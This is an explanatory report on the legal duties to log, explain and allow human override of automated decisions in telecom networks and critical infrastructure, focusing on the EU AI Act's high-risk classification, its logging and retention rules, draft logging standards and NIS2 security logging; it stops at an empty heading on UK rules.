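# Logging, explanation and human override of automated decisions in telecommunications and critical infrastructure: what the law requires

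## Automated decisions in networks and the duties to log, explain and override

Telephone and data networks, electricity grids, water supplies and transport systems are critical infrastructure because their failure would quickly harm many people. Their operators have relied on automatic controls for decades. A protective relay cuts off a damaged power line faster than any engineer could, and telephone exchanges have long routed calls without anyone at a switchboard. Operators now also use software for decisions that used to require an engineer's or a clerk's judgement, such as how to angle an antenna, whether a call is a scam or whether an applicant is likely to pay.

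An automated decision is a choice that software makes and puts into effect, or one that people adopt without real review. For example, if an employee confirms every fraud alert with a click, those decisions are automated even though a person formally made them.

Lawmakers and regulators attach three main duties to such decisions. An organisation may have to log them, so that someone can later find out what happened; explain them to the staff who run the system or to the people it affects; and let a person override them, by rejecting or stopping them. No single statute imposes all three duties on every automated decision in a network. The duties come from five bodies of law with different purposes, and which of these applies depends largely on what the software decides and about whom.

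### What operators automate today

Most automation in a telecom network manages the network itself. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the European telecom standards body ETSI, describes the aim as a network that configures itself when new equipment appears, tunes its own performance, repairs its own faults, reacts to security threats and improves with experience. In daily operation, software steers traffic away from a link before it becomes congested, changes radio settings and isolates failing components.

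BT, the British operator, uses such software to save electricity. Its system puts some 4G capacity carriers (slices of radio spectrum that add room for traffic) to sleep when few people need them. Machine learning predicts the quiet periods for each site separately, and the carriers wake automatically, according to Fierce Network's *BT embraces ‘cell sleep’ function to drive energy savings*. Other systems act too fast for people to review each decision. T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep American customers connected, according to the company's technology chief, quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

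Operators automate their networks mainly to cut costs. In *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, a survey by the telecom industry association TM Forum, respondents ranked cheaper operation and maintenance as their first reason and automatic fault repair as their second. Some operators estimate that they could resolve 95% of trouble tickets without human intervention, but this is a forecast by interested parties, not a measurement. TM Forum also claims that human error during network changes causes the overwhelming majority of outages, though it promotes automation and gives no figure. If the claim is even roughly right, putting a person back into the process does not automatically make a network safer.

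A smaller group of systems makes decisions about individual customers. Call-blocking software scores an incoming call by its number and calling pattern, and may block it before the phone rings. An automated credit check may refuse someone a contract. A fraud system may suspend an account whose usage resembles known fraud, such as a burst of calls to expensive foreign numbers. Each of these decisions affects one identifiable person, who may lose a phone line and everything that depends on it, whereas putting a radio carrier to sleep has a small effect on everyone nearby.

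The use of AI in telecom networks has grown quickly. In June 2023 BEREC (2023), the body that brings together Europe's national telecom regulators, still described most AI systems in the sector as under development. The companies it surveyed expected AI to become the norm in their operating procedures in roughly six to ten years. BEREC identified six areas of use: network planning, modelling of radio channels, spectrum sharing, service quality, security, and fraud detection. The risks it listed included the difficulty of explaining decisions and of assigning liability for errors. In TM Forum's 2026 survey, almost a third of respondents had introduced generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, into network operations.

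### A closed loop, step by step

The basic unit of network automation is the closed loop, software that measures a network, decides on a change and carries it out without waiting for a person. An ETSI standard of October 2025 defines it as operating without intervention from a human operator or any other management system, except possibly for the initial configuration.

The standard mentions an energy-saving loop for 10,000 cells (a cell is the area that one set of radio equipment covers). On a quiet night, such a loop might run as follows.

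1. Measure: the software collects traffic counts, alarms and current settings from the cells, and cleans the data.
2. Analyse: it works out what has happened, why, and what is likely to come next, for example that cell A will carry almost no traffic between one and five in the morning.
3. Decide: it selects an action, here putting one carrier in cell A to sleep.
4. Act: it translates the action into commands for the equipment and sends them.

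The cycle then starts again with new measurements, which include the effects of the last change. Entel Peru's *RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization* (2026) describes a check of these effects. After an energy-saving action, the system tracks performance in the affected cell and its neighbours, and flags the cell if any chosen indicator worsens beyond a threshold that staff have set.

People therefore shape a closed loop mostly in advance. They set its goals and thresholds, and they can write policies that limit when it may act alone, as ETSI has provided for in its work on fully automated network management. They may also receive status reports, but they do not approve individual changes. The 2025 standard states that closed loops automate management, "thereby taking control away from operators".

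The four steps matter for record-keeping because each produces different information. A record from the last step shows that a carrier was switched to sleep mode at 1.04 a.m. The reason is found in the second and third steps, which contain the traffic forecast and the rule that turned it into an action. An operator that stores only the commands will have to guess why its network acted as it did. The problem is worse with what ETSI calls closed-box loops, which arrive ready assembled and give the operator access to the external controls but not to the components inside.

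A loop can also have unexpected side effects. In ETSI's example, a loop changes a setting in cell A and expects to affect cells A to D, but the change also reaches cells E and F. The loop has no information about those two cells, so an investigator could not explain problems there from the loop's records alone. Loops running at the same time may conflict, for example when one saves energy and another extends coverage, and much of the standard deals with detecting and resolving such conflicts. The standard does call for operators to keep information about past loops, but the purpose it gives is creating new loops, which may not require the detail an investigator would want.

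### Levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5

The industry grades networks by how much of this work people still do. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024) splits the work into five tasks. Four correspond to the steps of the loop. The fifth, intent handling, means turning a general goal, such as good video quality at peak hours, into detailed instructions and checking whether the network met the goal.

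| Level | Measure | Analyse | Decide | Act | Handle intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | People | People | Shared | People |
| 2, preliminary | Shared | Shared | People | Software | People |
| 3, intermediate | Software | Shared | Shared | Software | People |
| 4, advanced | Software | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
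| 5, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The important step for oversight is from level 2 to level 3, where people make only some of the decisions. At level 4 they make no routine decisions and help only to translate goals. Under a note to ETSI's table, a decision reviewed by a human takes priority over a conflicting one from the system at every level. The note does not require anyone to review decisions, however, and at level 5 the whole workflow runs without human intervention.

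TM Forum uses a similar scale. In its March 2026 report, which has the most recent figures, 21% of respondents rated their company at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Fierce Network. The survey covered 125 people at 80 companies, so the increase amounts to two or three respondents and may not reflect a real change.

Other estimates differ, some of them widely. TM Forum places most operators between levels 2 and 3, but Fierce Network cites an Accenture study that found 79% of operators at level 0 or 1. In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations rated themselves between levels 1 and 3, a range too wide to settle the disagreement. Most of these figures are companies' self-assessments, and TM Forum has found its own scoring tool excessively subjective.

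A company-wide average also hides how particular decisions are made, which matters most here. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* breaks down the self-assessments of 45 operators, none of them North American, by task. Bain is a consultancy that works with TM Forum on the scoring tool. Energy saving scored 3.9 on average, fault management 2.7, and changes to network equipment and configuration only 1.9. Bain puts most operators at level 1 or 2 across their whole networks. So a company can truthfully describe itself as lightly automated even if one of its automated control loops switches transmitters off and on all night without anyone approving the changes.

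### Logs, explanations and overrides are different things

People in the industry often mention these safeguards in one breath, and the laws do not always keep them apart either. Their meanings differ.

A log is a record that a system automatically writes of an event and when it happened. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct what was decided, on what inputs and by whom. An explanation is an account of why a system reached a decision, in terms its recipient can use. For example, an engineer may need to know the threshold that a measurement crossed, while a customer needs to know what in her account set off the alarm.

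Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor a system, understand its output and intervene. Override is a form of intervention in which a person rejects, reverses or stops what the system has decided. Override can exist with little oversight, as when a system has a stop button that nobody is trained to use. An engineer who monitors a system but lacks the authority to stop it can't exercise oversight or override in any useful sense.

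A company can log an automated decision, explain it or let staff override it without doing the other two. Suppose that a fraud system suspends a customer's phone line at 2.14 a.m. The system may log the time, the account number and a fraud score of 0.93, but the customer cannot learn from this log why her line was suspended, and the call-centre agent who reads it may have no way to restore the line. At a second company, the agent can tell her that the suspension followed forty calls to premium numbers abroad, even if the system kept no record of the decision and the agent cannot reverse it. At a third, the agent can restore the line, but neither of them learns why it was suspended and nothing is recorded. None of these companies has an audit trail, which would need to link the calls, the version of the fraud model, the score, the threshold and the name of whoever restored the line to the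 same event.

How much weight each safeguard has to carry depends on how freely the software acts. Forbes and colleagues describe four settings for AI that writes security policies, such as the firewall rules that decide which traffic may enter a network:

- the AI only recommends, and a person approves every change;
- it makes low-risk changes itself and passes significant ones to a person;
- it acts alone in some parts of the network, while critical parts stay under direct human control;
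- it acts alone, with full audit trails and the ability to roll changes back.

Under the last setting, people reconstruct what happened and repair the damage afterwards instead of approving decisions beforehand. That may be good enough for a misjudged energy setting, but rolling back a firewall rule will not recover an emergency call that failed while the rule was in force. Forbes and colleagues leave the choice of setting to each organisation's governance, but note that regulation already requires a human to validate the AI's decisions in many scenarios.

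### Five kinds of law

That regulation falls into five groups, which differ in what brings a decision within their reach.

Under AI law, duties depend on the system and its purpose. The main example, the EU AI Act, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. BEREC noted in 2023 that the Commission's original proposal put certain AI systems for road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity in that category but left out telecom networks. Companies told BEREC that networks should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final Act added critical digital infrastructure to the list, with important practical limits.

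Data protection law protects the people whose data organisations process. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people specific rights when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Cybersecurity and resilience laws, such as the EU's NIS2 Directive on the security of networks and information systems, require operators of important services to manage risks and report serious incidents, whatever technology caused them. Telecom rules govern the service itself, including when a carrier may block a call. Safety and reliability standards govern physical equipment and the people who run it. Some are voluntary, but those of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind the companies that run the continent's main power grid.

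| Kind of law | Example | Log | Explain | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection | GDPR | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity and resilience | NIS2 Directive | Indirectly | No | No |
| Telecom rules | US call-blocking rules | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Safety and reliability standards | NERC standards | Yes, for security events | No | Indirectly |

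"Indirectly" means that the law does not state the duty but is hard to obey without meeting it. For example, a company can hardly report a security incident properly if it kept no records of it. "Partly" means that the duty covers only some blocked calls or some of the people involved. The first row describes the AI Act as it will work once its postponed high-risk duties apply.

Only that first row has a plain yes under all three duties. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared telecom, cybersecurity, data protection and AI laws in ten countries and found little coordination between the fields. Telecom law dealt mostly with familiar concerns such as unauthorised access and data breaches, and did little to address opaque decisions or models that lose accuracy as conditions change. However, a law can bind an AI system without mentioning AI. The GDPR's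 rules on automated decisions, for example, apply to a simple scoring formula as well as a neural network.

If software alone suspends a customer's line, the GDPR can give her a right to an explanation and to human review. When a control loop puts a radio carrier to sleep based on total traffic in a cell, the decision is not about any particular person, so those rights do not arise. Unless the loop also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, an EU operator's duties come mainly from security law, which requires it to manage the risk and report a serious outage, but not to explain to anyone why the carrier was asleep.

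## Which AI systems in critical infrastructure count as high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act's logging, documentation and human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, so an operator first has to know which of its systems are high-risk. In critical infrastructure, this depends mainly on whether a system protects people or equipment from physical harm, and far less on how much of a network it controls or how freely it acts. A fire alarm controller in a data centre can be high-risk, while a control loop that switches radio carriers into sleep mode across a whole country probably is not.

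Both answers follow from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the Act in detail and give worked examples. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, and published the draft on 19 May. It then extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted a final version as of 20 November.

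Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow the Commission's interpretation.

### The test in the Act

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which certain uses of AI are high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems that their provider intends as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name.

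Article 3(14) defines a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this definition two months after the draft guidelines appeared. A component of a product or of an AI system now qualifies in either of two ways:

- by its purpose, if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property;
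- by its failure, if a malfunction would endanger the health and safety of people or property.

The amendment's recitals, or introductory paragraphs, explain the EU legislators' aims. According to one, a system has no safety purpose if it only does things such as optimise performance, make a service more efficient, automate work or add convenience.

Article 3(62) takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running. Infrastructure is critical under that directive if an essential service needs it. The European Commission lists the digital services concerned: internet exchange points, domain name services, top-level domain registries, cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks, trust services such as electronic signatures, and public communications networks and services. Telecom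 operators therefore belong to a listed sector, but an AI system in a telecom network still has to be a safety component to be high-risk.

The AI Act includes critical infrastructure among its high-risk areas because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and appreciably disrupt ordinary social and economic activity (Recital 55). The recital's two examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

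### Six safety functions

The European Commission reads all this narrowly. It asks whether the AI system "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure" against risks that would lead to physical harm to people or physical damage to property. Under the draft, a system does so only if it performs one of six functions:

1. It detects dangerous situations, such as abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure.
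2. It detects the need for maintenance or inspection that would be dangerous to omit, for example because a part has worn out.
3. It prevents harm, for example by stopping an operation from starting when something is abnormal.
4. It controls or limits possible harm by adjusting how the infrastructure behaves.
5. It mitigates the consequences of a dangerous condition, for example by triggering a safe stop.
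6. It controls or supervises another system that performs a safety function.

Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise fall outside this high-risk category. In the Commission's road examples, software that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, but a platform that analyses the same traffic to improve its flow is not, because it does not directly trigger changes that affect safety.

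Components that solely prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of someone's rights, are also excluded. Recital 55 itself excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity. The draft's example is software that monitors a grid operator's communication network for intruders and runs independently of the operator's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. An AI system that only writes firewall rules would also be excluded, even though a bad rule could block an emergency call.

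The Commission also wants anyone classifying an AI system to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This factor is very important in its examples. In one, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

The table gives some of the draft's examples.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
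|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Prevents damage to the building and harm to people |
| Optimising a telecom or other digital network | No | Improves service, with no direct safety function |
| Predicting network load | No | Same |
| Pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes | Named in Recital 55 |
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
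| Detecting grid anomalies to improve future operation | No | Only informs people |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Cameras, radar and drone control around an electricity site | Yes | Protects the site physically |

Most of the telecom automation described earlier is therefore outside point 2. BT's system for putting radio carriers to sleep optimises energy use, and TM Forum's automated trouble tickets almost exactly match one of the draft's excluded examples. Call-blocking and fraud software is probably outside as well, because it protects customers from deception and financial loss rather than physical harm. Credit checks on individual customers fall under a separate entry in Annex III, which covers credit scoring.

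Point 2 excludes some energy systems regardless of what the software does. It does not cover oil or hydrogen. It also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, which other EU law governs, but may cover the electricity transmission parts of a nuclear plant.

### The limit to identified critical entities

In the European Commission's reading, an AI system with a safety function is high-risk only if a "critical entity" uses it, meaning an organisation that an EU member state has identified as critical under the CER Directive. The same fire alarm controller would be high-risk in a data centre owned by a critical entity, but not in an identical one owned by another organisation.

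This limit is the Commission's interpretation, and the Act could be read without it. The definition that Article 3(62) borrows depends on whether a network or facility is necessary for an essential service, not on whether a government has listed its owner. The Commission's reading draws a clear boundary, but it makes an EU classification depend on national choices. If one country lists a regional grid company and its neighbour leaves out a similar one, the same software is high-risk only in the first country. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that classification will have a uniform effect in all member states.

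The CER Directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many systems this identification brings under the AI Act, because a company's status as a critical entity may be confidential.

Confidentiality also makes classification difficult for providers, who must classify a system before they sell it but may not know whether a customer is a critical entity. The Commission says a provider can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for any customer. A critical entity can also require compliance in its purchasing contract without revealing why. The buyer will often have to raise the matter, since it may be the only party that knows the rules apply.

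### Why adding a human does not change the class

If a grid operator buys software to detect dangerous overloads and has an engineer confirm every alarm, the system is still high-risk. The European Commission reasons that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the engineer's confirmation does not change. Human oversight is also one of the duties that high-risk status brings. If it removed that status, a provider could avoid all the duties by promising human oversight.

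What people do can still matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, without materially changing it;
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
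- prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The Commission interprets these conditions strictly. Software that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and software that recommends a specific action does more than preparatory work. In a grid control room, a tool that converts inspection reports into a common format could qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks alarms by urgency probably could not. Systems that profile individuals, for example by evaluating or predicting their behaviour or reliability, can never qualify.

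Providers assess for themselves whether a system counts as high-risk. They must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. Providers must also register the system in an EU database. The European Union simplified the registration form in July 2026 but kept the obligation to register.

### Linked agents count as one system

When several AI systems work together towards a high-risk purpose, the European Commission treats them as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence and may pass work to one another.

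An electricity network might have three AI agents. One cleans the sensor data, another forecasts the load on each line, and the last disconnects a line when the forecast shows a dangerous overload. If a critical entity uses them, all three would be assessed as one high-risk system, because the first two feed a decision that protects the grid from damage. This applies even though a demand forecast is not high-risk by itself and cleaning data looks like a narrow procedural task. The data-cleaning agent also loses any exemption it would have had under Article 6(3).

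Parts that are separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose are not high-risk. If the same forecast also goes to a finance department that buys electricity, that connection does not make the purchasing software high-risk. The closed loops described earlier need this analysis because different suppliers may provide the measuring, analysing, deciding and acting steps. A supplier that looks only at its own module could misjudge whether it is high-risk.

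### Problems with the narrow reading

The largest gap concerns telecom networks. An AI system might, for example, reroute calls when part of a mobile network fails. If it malfunctions during a storm, thousands of people could be unable to call an ambulance, and some may die, even though no mast or cable is damaged. Under the draft, this system is probably not high-risk, because it protects the availability of a service and not the physical integrity of the network. The European Commission accepts that traffic optimisation may affect the availability of services, but does not consider this enough to make a system high-risk. A separate entry in Annex III covers AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, but not the network that carries the calls.

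Recital 55 offers some support for a wider reading, because it describes safety components as systems that directly protect either the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. The draft in effect merges these alternatives, so that a system must protect people by protecting the infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page is closer to the recital, describing infrastructure safety components as those whose failure could put citizens' life and health at risk.

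However, the recital does not cover every serious outage. It mentions disruption to social and economic life together with danger to life and health, not as a substitute for it. A failure that stopped card payments for a day would be costly, but even on the wider reading it would be a weak case for high-risk status, much weaker than a loss of emergency calls.

The definition of a safety component in Article 3(14) raises a similar difficulty. It includes components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose, and the European Union kept that part when it rewrote the definition in July 2026. The Commission applies it to ordinary products in its draft guidelines. An AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently counts as a safety component because a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines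 On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. For infrastructure, the only test in the draft is whether the system performs one of the six safety functions. An AI system that optimises a boiler can therefore be a safety component while one that optimises a regional grid is not, even if a fault in the grid would endanger more people.

The Commission has reasons for being restrictive, but they don't justify dropping the failure test for infrastructure. The legislators wanted the high-risk class to be targeted and proportionate, and a broad failure test could bring in nearly all software in a power grid or telephone network, since almost any fault there might eventually hurt someone. Article 3(14) also refers to a component "of a product or of an AI system", which fits a boiler better than a national network. The July recital supports excluding pure optimisation, at least under the purpose test.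 However, a requirement that the danger be direct and serious would have kept the class small without dropping the failure test.

Some of the draft's examples also contradict its principles:

- **Wear and maintenance.** Detecting worn parts that could endanger people is one of the six safety functions. Yet the draft excludes predictive maintenance for roads, on the ground that it is one precaution among several and the road system can function without it.
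- **Extra protection.** An AI system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, even though the bridge can be managed without it. The Commission compares it to an emergency button. Here being an addition to the normal system counts in favour of high-risk status, while for road maintenance it counts against.
- **Grid warnings.** Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution is high-risk. A system that warns the control centre of an impending outage, so that an operator can switch loads, is not.

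The last pair matters most to grid companies, because the two descriptions could fit the same product. The Commission excludes the warning system partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the operator more options. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement does not affect classification. The Commission adds in the draft that a false warning would not cause an outage, but it does not consider a missed warning, which is the more dangerous error once people have learned to rely on the system.

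Backups also complicate classification. Critical infrastructure normally has several layers of protection, so a provider can often point to another system that should prevent the harm. If that were always enough to take an AI system out of the high-risk class, few systems would remain in it. Classification would also depend on each customer's equipment, which the provider may not know when it classifies the product. The final guidelines could solve this by specifying how independent and effective a backup has to be.

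Until then, a company with a borderline system has an incentive to describe it as an adviser or an optimiser, but that description alone will not determine whether the system is high-risk. Legal 500 explains that, under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by restricting use in its terms if its marketing promotes a high-risk use.

### Radio equipment and other products

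A system outside Annex III may still be high-risk through product law. Article 6(1) applies when an AI system is a product covered by certain EU product legislation, or a safety component of one, and that legislation requires a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. The European Commission lists radio equipment among these products, so an AI function inside a base station could be high-risk. Neither the infrastructure entry's limit to critical entities nor the exemption in Article 6(3) applies to systems classified under Article 6(1).

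Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer check its own product instead of using an outside body if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. Mondaq reports from the draft that choosing this option does not remove high-risk status. The European Union confirmed in July 2026 that manufacturers of high-risk systems can continue to rely on harmonised standards where the product law allows it.

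Under the July amendment, most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding ones to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. This could affect AI inside equipment such as industrial pumps.

### Dates and systems already in use

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gave the same dates on 3 December 2026.

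The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because under the amendment the duties start on the new dates whether or not the standards are ready.

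The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in July 2026 that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a grid protection system in November 2027, it can continue to sell identical units in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

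Infrastructure equipment often stays in service for decades, so some safety systems may never come under the Act. Software that changes often is less likely to stay exempt, because a significant redesign after December 2027 would bring the system under the full requirements, including a conformity assessment, even if the operator has used earlier versions for years.

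## What must be logged, and for how long

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to log their own operation, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. The Act lets providers decide almost entirely what the logs contain. Security laws specify in more detail which events to record, and they apply whether or not the software uses AI, but they are meant to help detect intruders and investigate incidents. An operator can therefore obey every logging rule that applies to it and still be unable to show why its software changed a setting.

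### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they are technically able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". This wording is from the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the law firm Osborne Clarke prepared after the July 2026 amendments. The amendments did not change the article.

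The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. They have to cover events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification, meaning a change outside the original conformity assessment that affects its compliance or alters its purpose;
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider reviews experience with the system after selling it;
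- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a grid company.

These tasks do not include settling a dispute about a particular decision. Suppose a grid company uses AI to detect dangerous overloads. The provider could log every alarm, sensor fault and software update, and plausibly claim to have met Article 12. It is less clear whether the system must also log each line check that raised no alarm, which is the record an investigator would want most after a missed overload.

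Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

### Why only biometric systems have a list of fields

Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

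The Act does not explain why it lists required log contents only for these systems, but its structure suggests a reason. These systems all do the same job, so one list fits them all. The rest of Annex III ranges from marking exams to supplying gas, and a list that suited both would be too general to be useful. The verifiers' names are also needed to show compliance with Article 14(5), which normally requires at least two people to confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it.

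Extending the same list to infrastructure would not solve the problem, because the list omits the software version and the similarity score behind a match. Even a complete biometric log may therefore not explain why the system picked out one face and not another.

### Six months is a minimum

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places nearly the same duty on deployers.

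Six months is therefore not always enough. A grid protection system might act only in severe winter storms, and its provider could hardly call it appropriate to delete one winter's records before the next begins. However, the Act does not say how to work out the longer period, so no clear rule stops a company from deleting its logs after six months.

Other laws can lengthen or shorten the minimum. The Act mentions data protection law, which may require a company to delete personal data sooner. That requirement matters more for a system that logs people's movements than for one that logs water pressure.

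Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a supplier runs the system on its own servers, the supplier may hold all the logs and the operator none. The Act does not define control, and it does not oblige a supplier to give customers copies on request. An operator that expects to need the logs should secure access in its purchasing contract.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the system's technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator could therefore learn in year nine how the provider designed and tested a grid protection system, but the logs of what the system did on a particular night may have been deleted in the first year.

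### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards are meant to give providers more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers logging for AI systems in general. prEN 18229-1 comes from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as its link to the AI Act, so that a company that follows the European standard can benefit from a legal presumption of compliance.

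The international text reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. In November, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, still listed the German version as a project with a planned number. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027.

After the standards bodies missed their first deadline, the European Commission's new request gave them until August 2026, according to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union. If CEN keeps to its plan, the logging standard will be nine months late and will appear only six months before the high-risk duties for infrastructure begin. The Commission must then review the standard and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal before it creates a presumption of compliance, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

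To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the comment stage has a positive outcome. They then leave comments from that stage for the next version. If they skip the vote on the logging standard, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, gives a broad list of what a log can contain, including inputs, outputs, decisions and snapshots of the model's state. An entry can record the time, the component that generated it, the type of event, the data involved and a severity rating. One example of an event is a user overriding the system.

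Most of this is optional, but the draft requires companies to select events according to risk and justify their selection in the technical documentation. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, the mandatory content is details of errors, the steps taken to handle them, and context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. Such a log would help an engineer find out why a system crashed, but it would help less when a system works as designed and makes a poor choice, because that produces no error message.

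The European draft has a similar limit. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to check whether the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log that meets this definition could reveal an unauthorised version, but it need not show whether a particular decision was sound.

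In other respects the CEN draft improves on the Act. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which could cover the missed overload. If a hazardous situation that the provider has identified could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires logs to be kept until someone can identify that harm and attribute it to a cause. Death is irreversible, so logs from many infrastructure safety systems would have to be kept for longer than six months. A purely commercial loss would probably not extend the retention period, because the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights.

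Neither draft treats the choice of events to log as final. ISO/IEC warns that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and CEN's draft includes a clause on continually reassessing the choice. Reassessment will improve later logs, but it can't recover inputs that the system didn't record at the time of an accident.

### Security logging in the EU

Operators also have to keep security records, though in the EU this duty is only indirect. Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive requires telecom operators, energy companies and others to take appropriate and proportionate security measures in ten areas, including incident handling, business continuity and access control, but it does not mention logs.

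*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* sets out these general duties in detail for part of the digital sector. It covers cloud, data-centre and domain name (DNS) services, content delivery networks, companies that manage other firms' IT, and several kinds of online platform. It does not list telecom operators as such, but one that also runs a data centre or sells cloud services may be covered for that business.

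Section 3.2 of the regulation's annex deals with monitoring and logging. Where appropriate, the logs must include:

- network traffic in and out;
- changes to user accounts and permissions, logins, and everything that administrators do;
- access or changes to critical configuration and backup files;
- use of network equipment, and the load on systems and their performance;
- records from firewalls, antivirus software and other security tools;
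- physical access to buildings, and environmental events;
- any starting, stopping or pausing of the logs themselves.

The annex sets no retention period. Each company chooses one in advance and must back up its logs for that long. It must also synchronise its systems' clocks as far as feasible, because investigators cannot put events from two machines in order if the clocks show different times.

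The phrase "where appropriate" gives companies some freedom, but the Commission expects a company that considers a requirement inappropriate or unfeasible to document its reasons. A very small company with too few staff to divide sensitive tasks between different people can consider closer supervision by management or more logging instead.

When a telecom operator's AI tool runs in a commercial cloud, EU law lists the events that the cloud company should log on its servers, but it has no equivalent list for the radio network that the tool controls. National laws that implement NIS2 can add one, so logging requirements may differ from country to country.

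### Thirteen months in the UK

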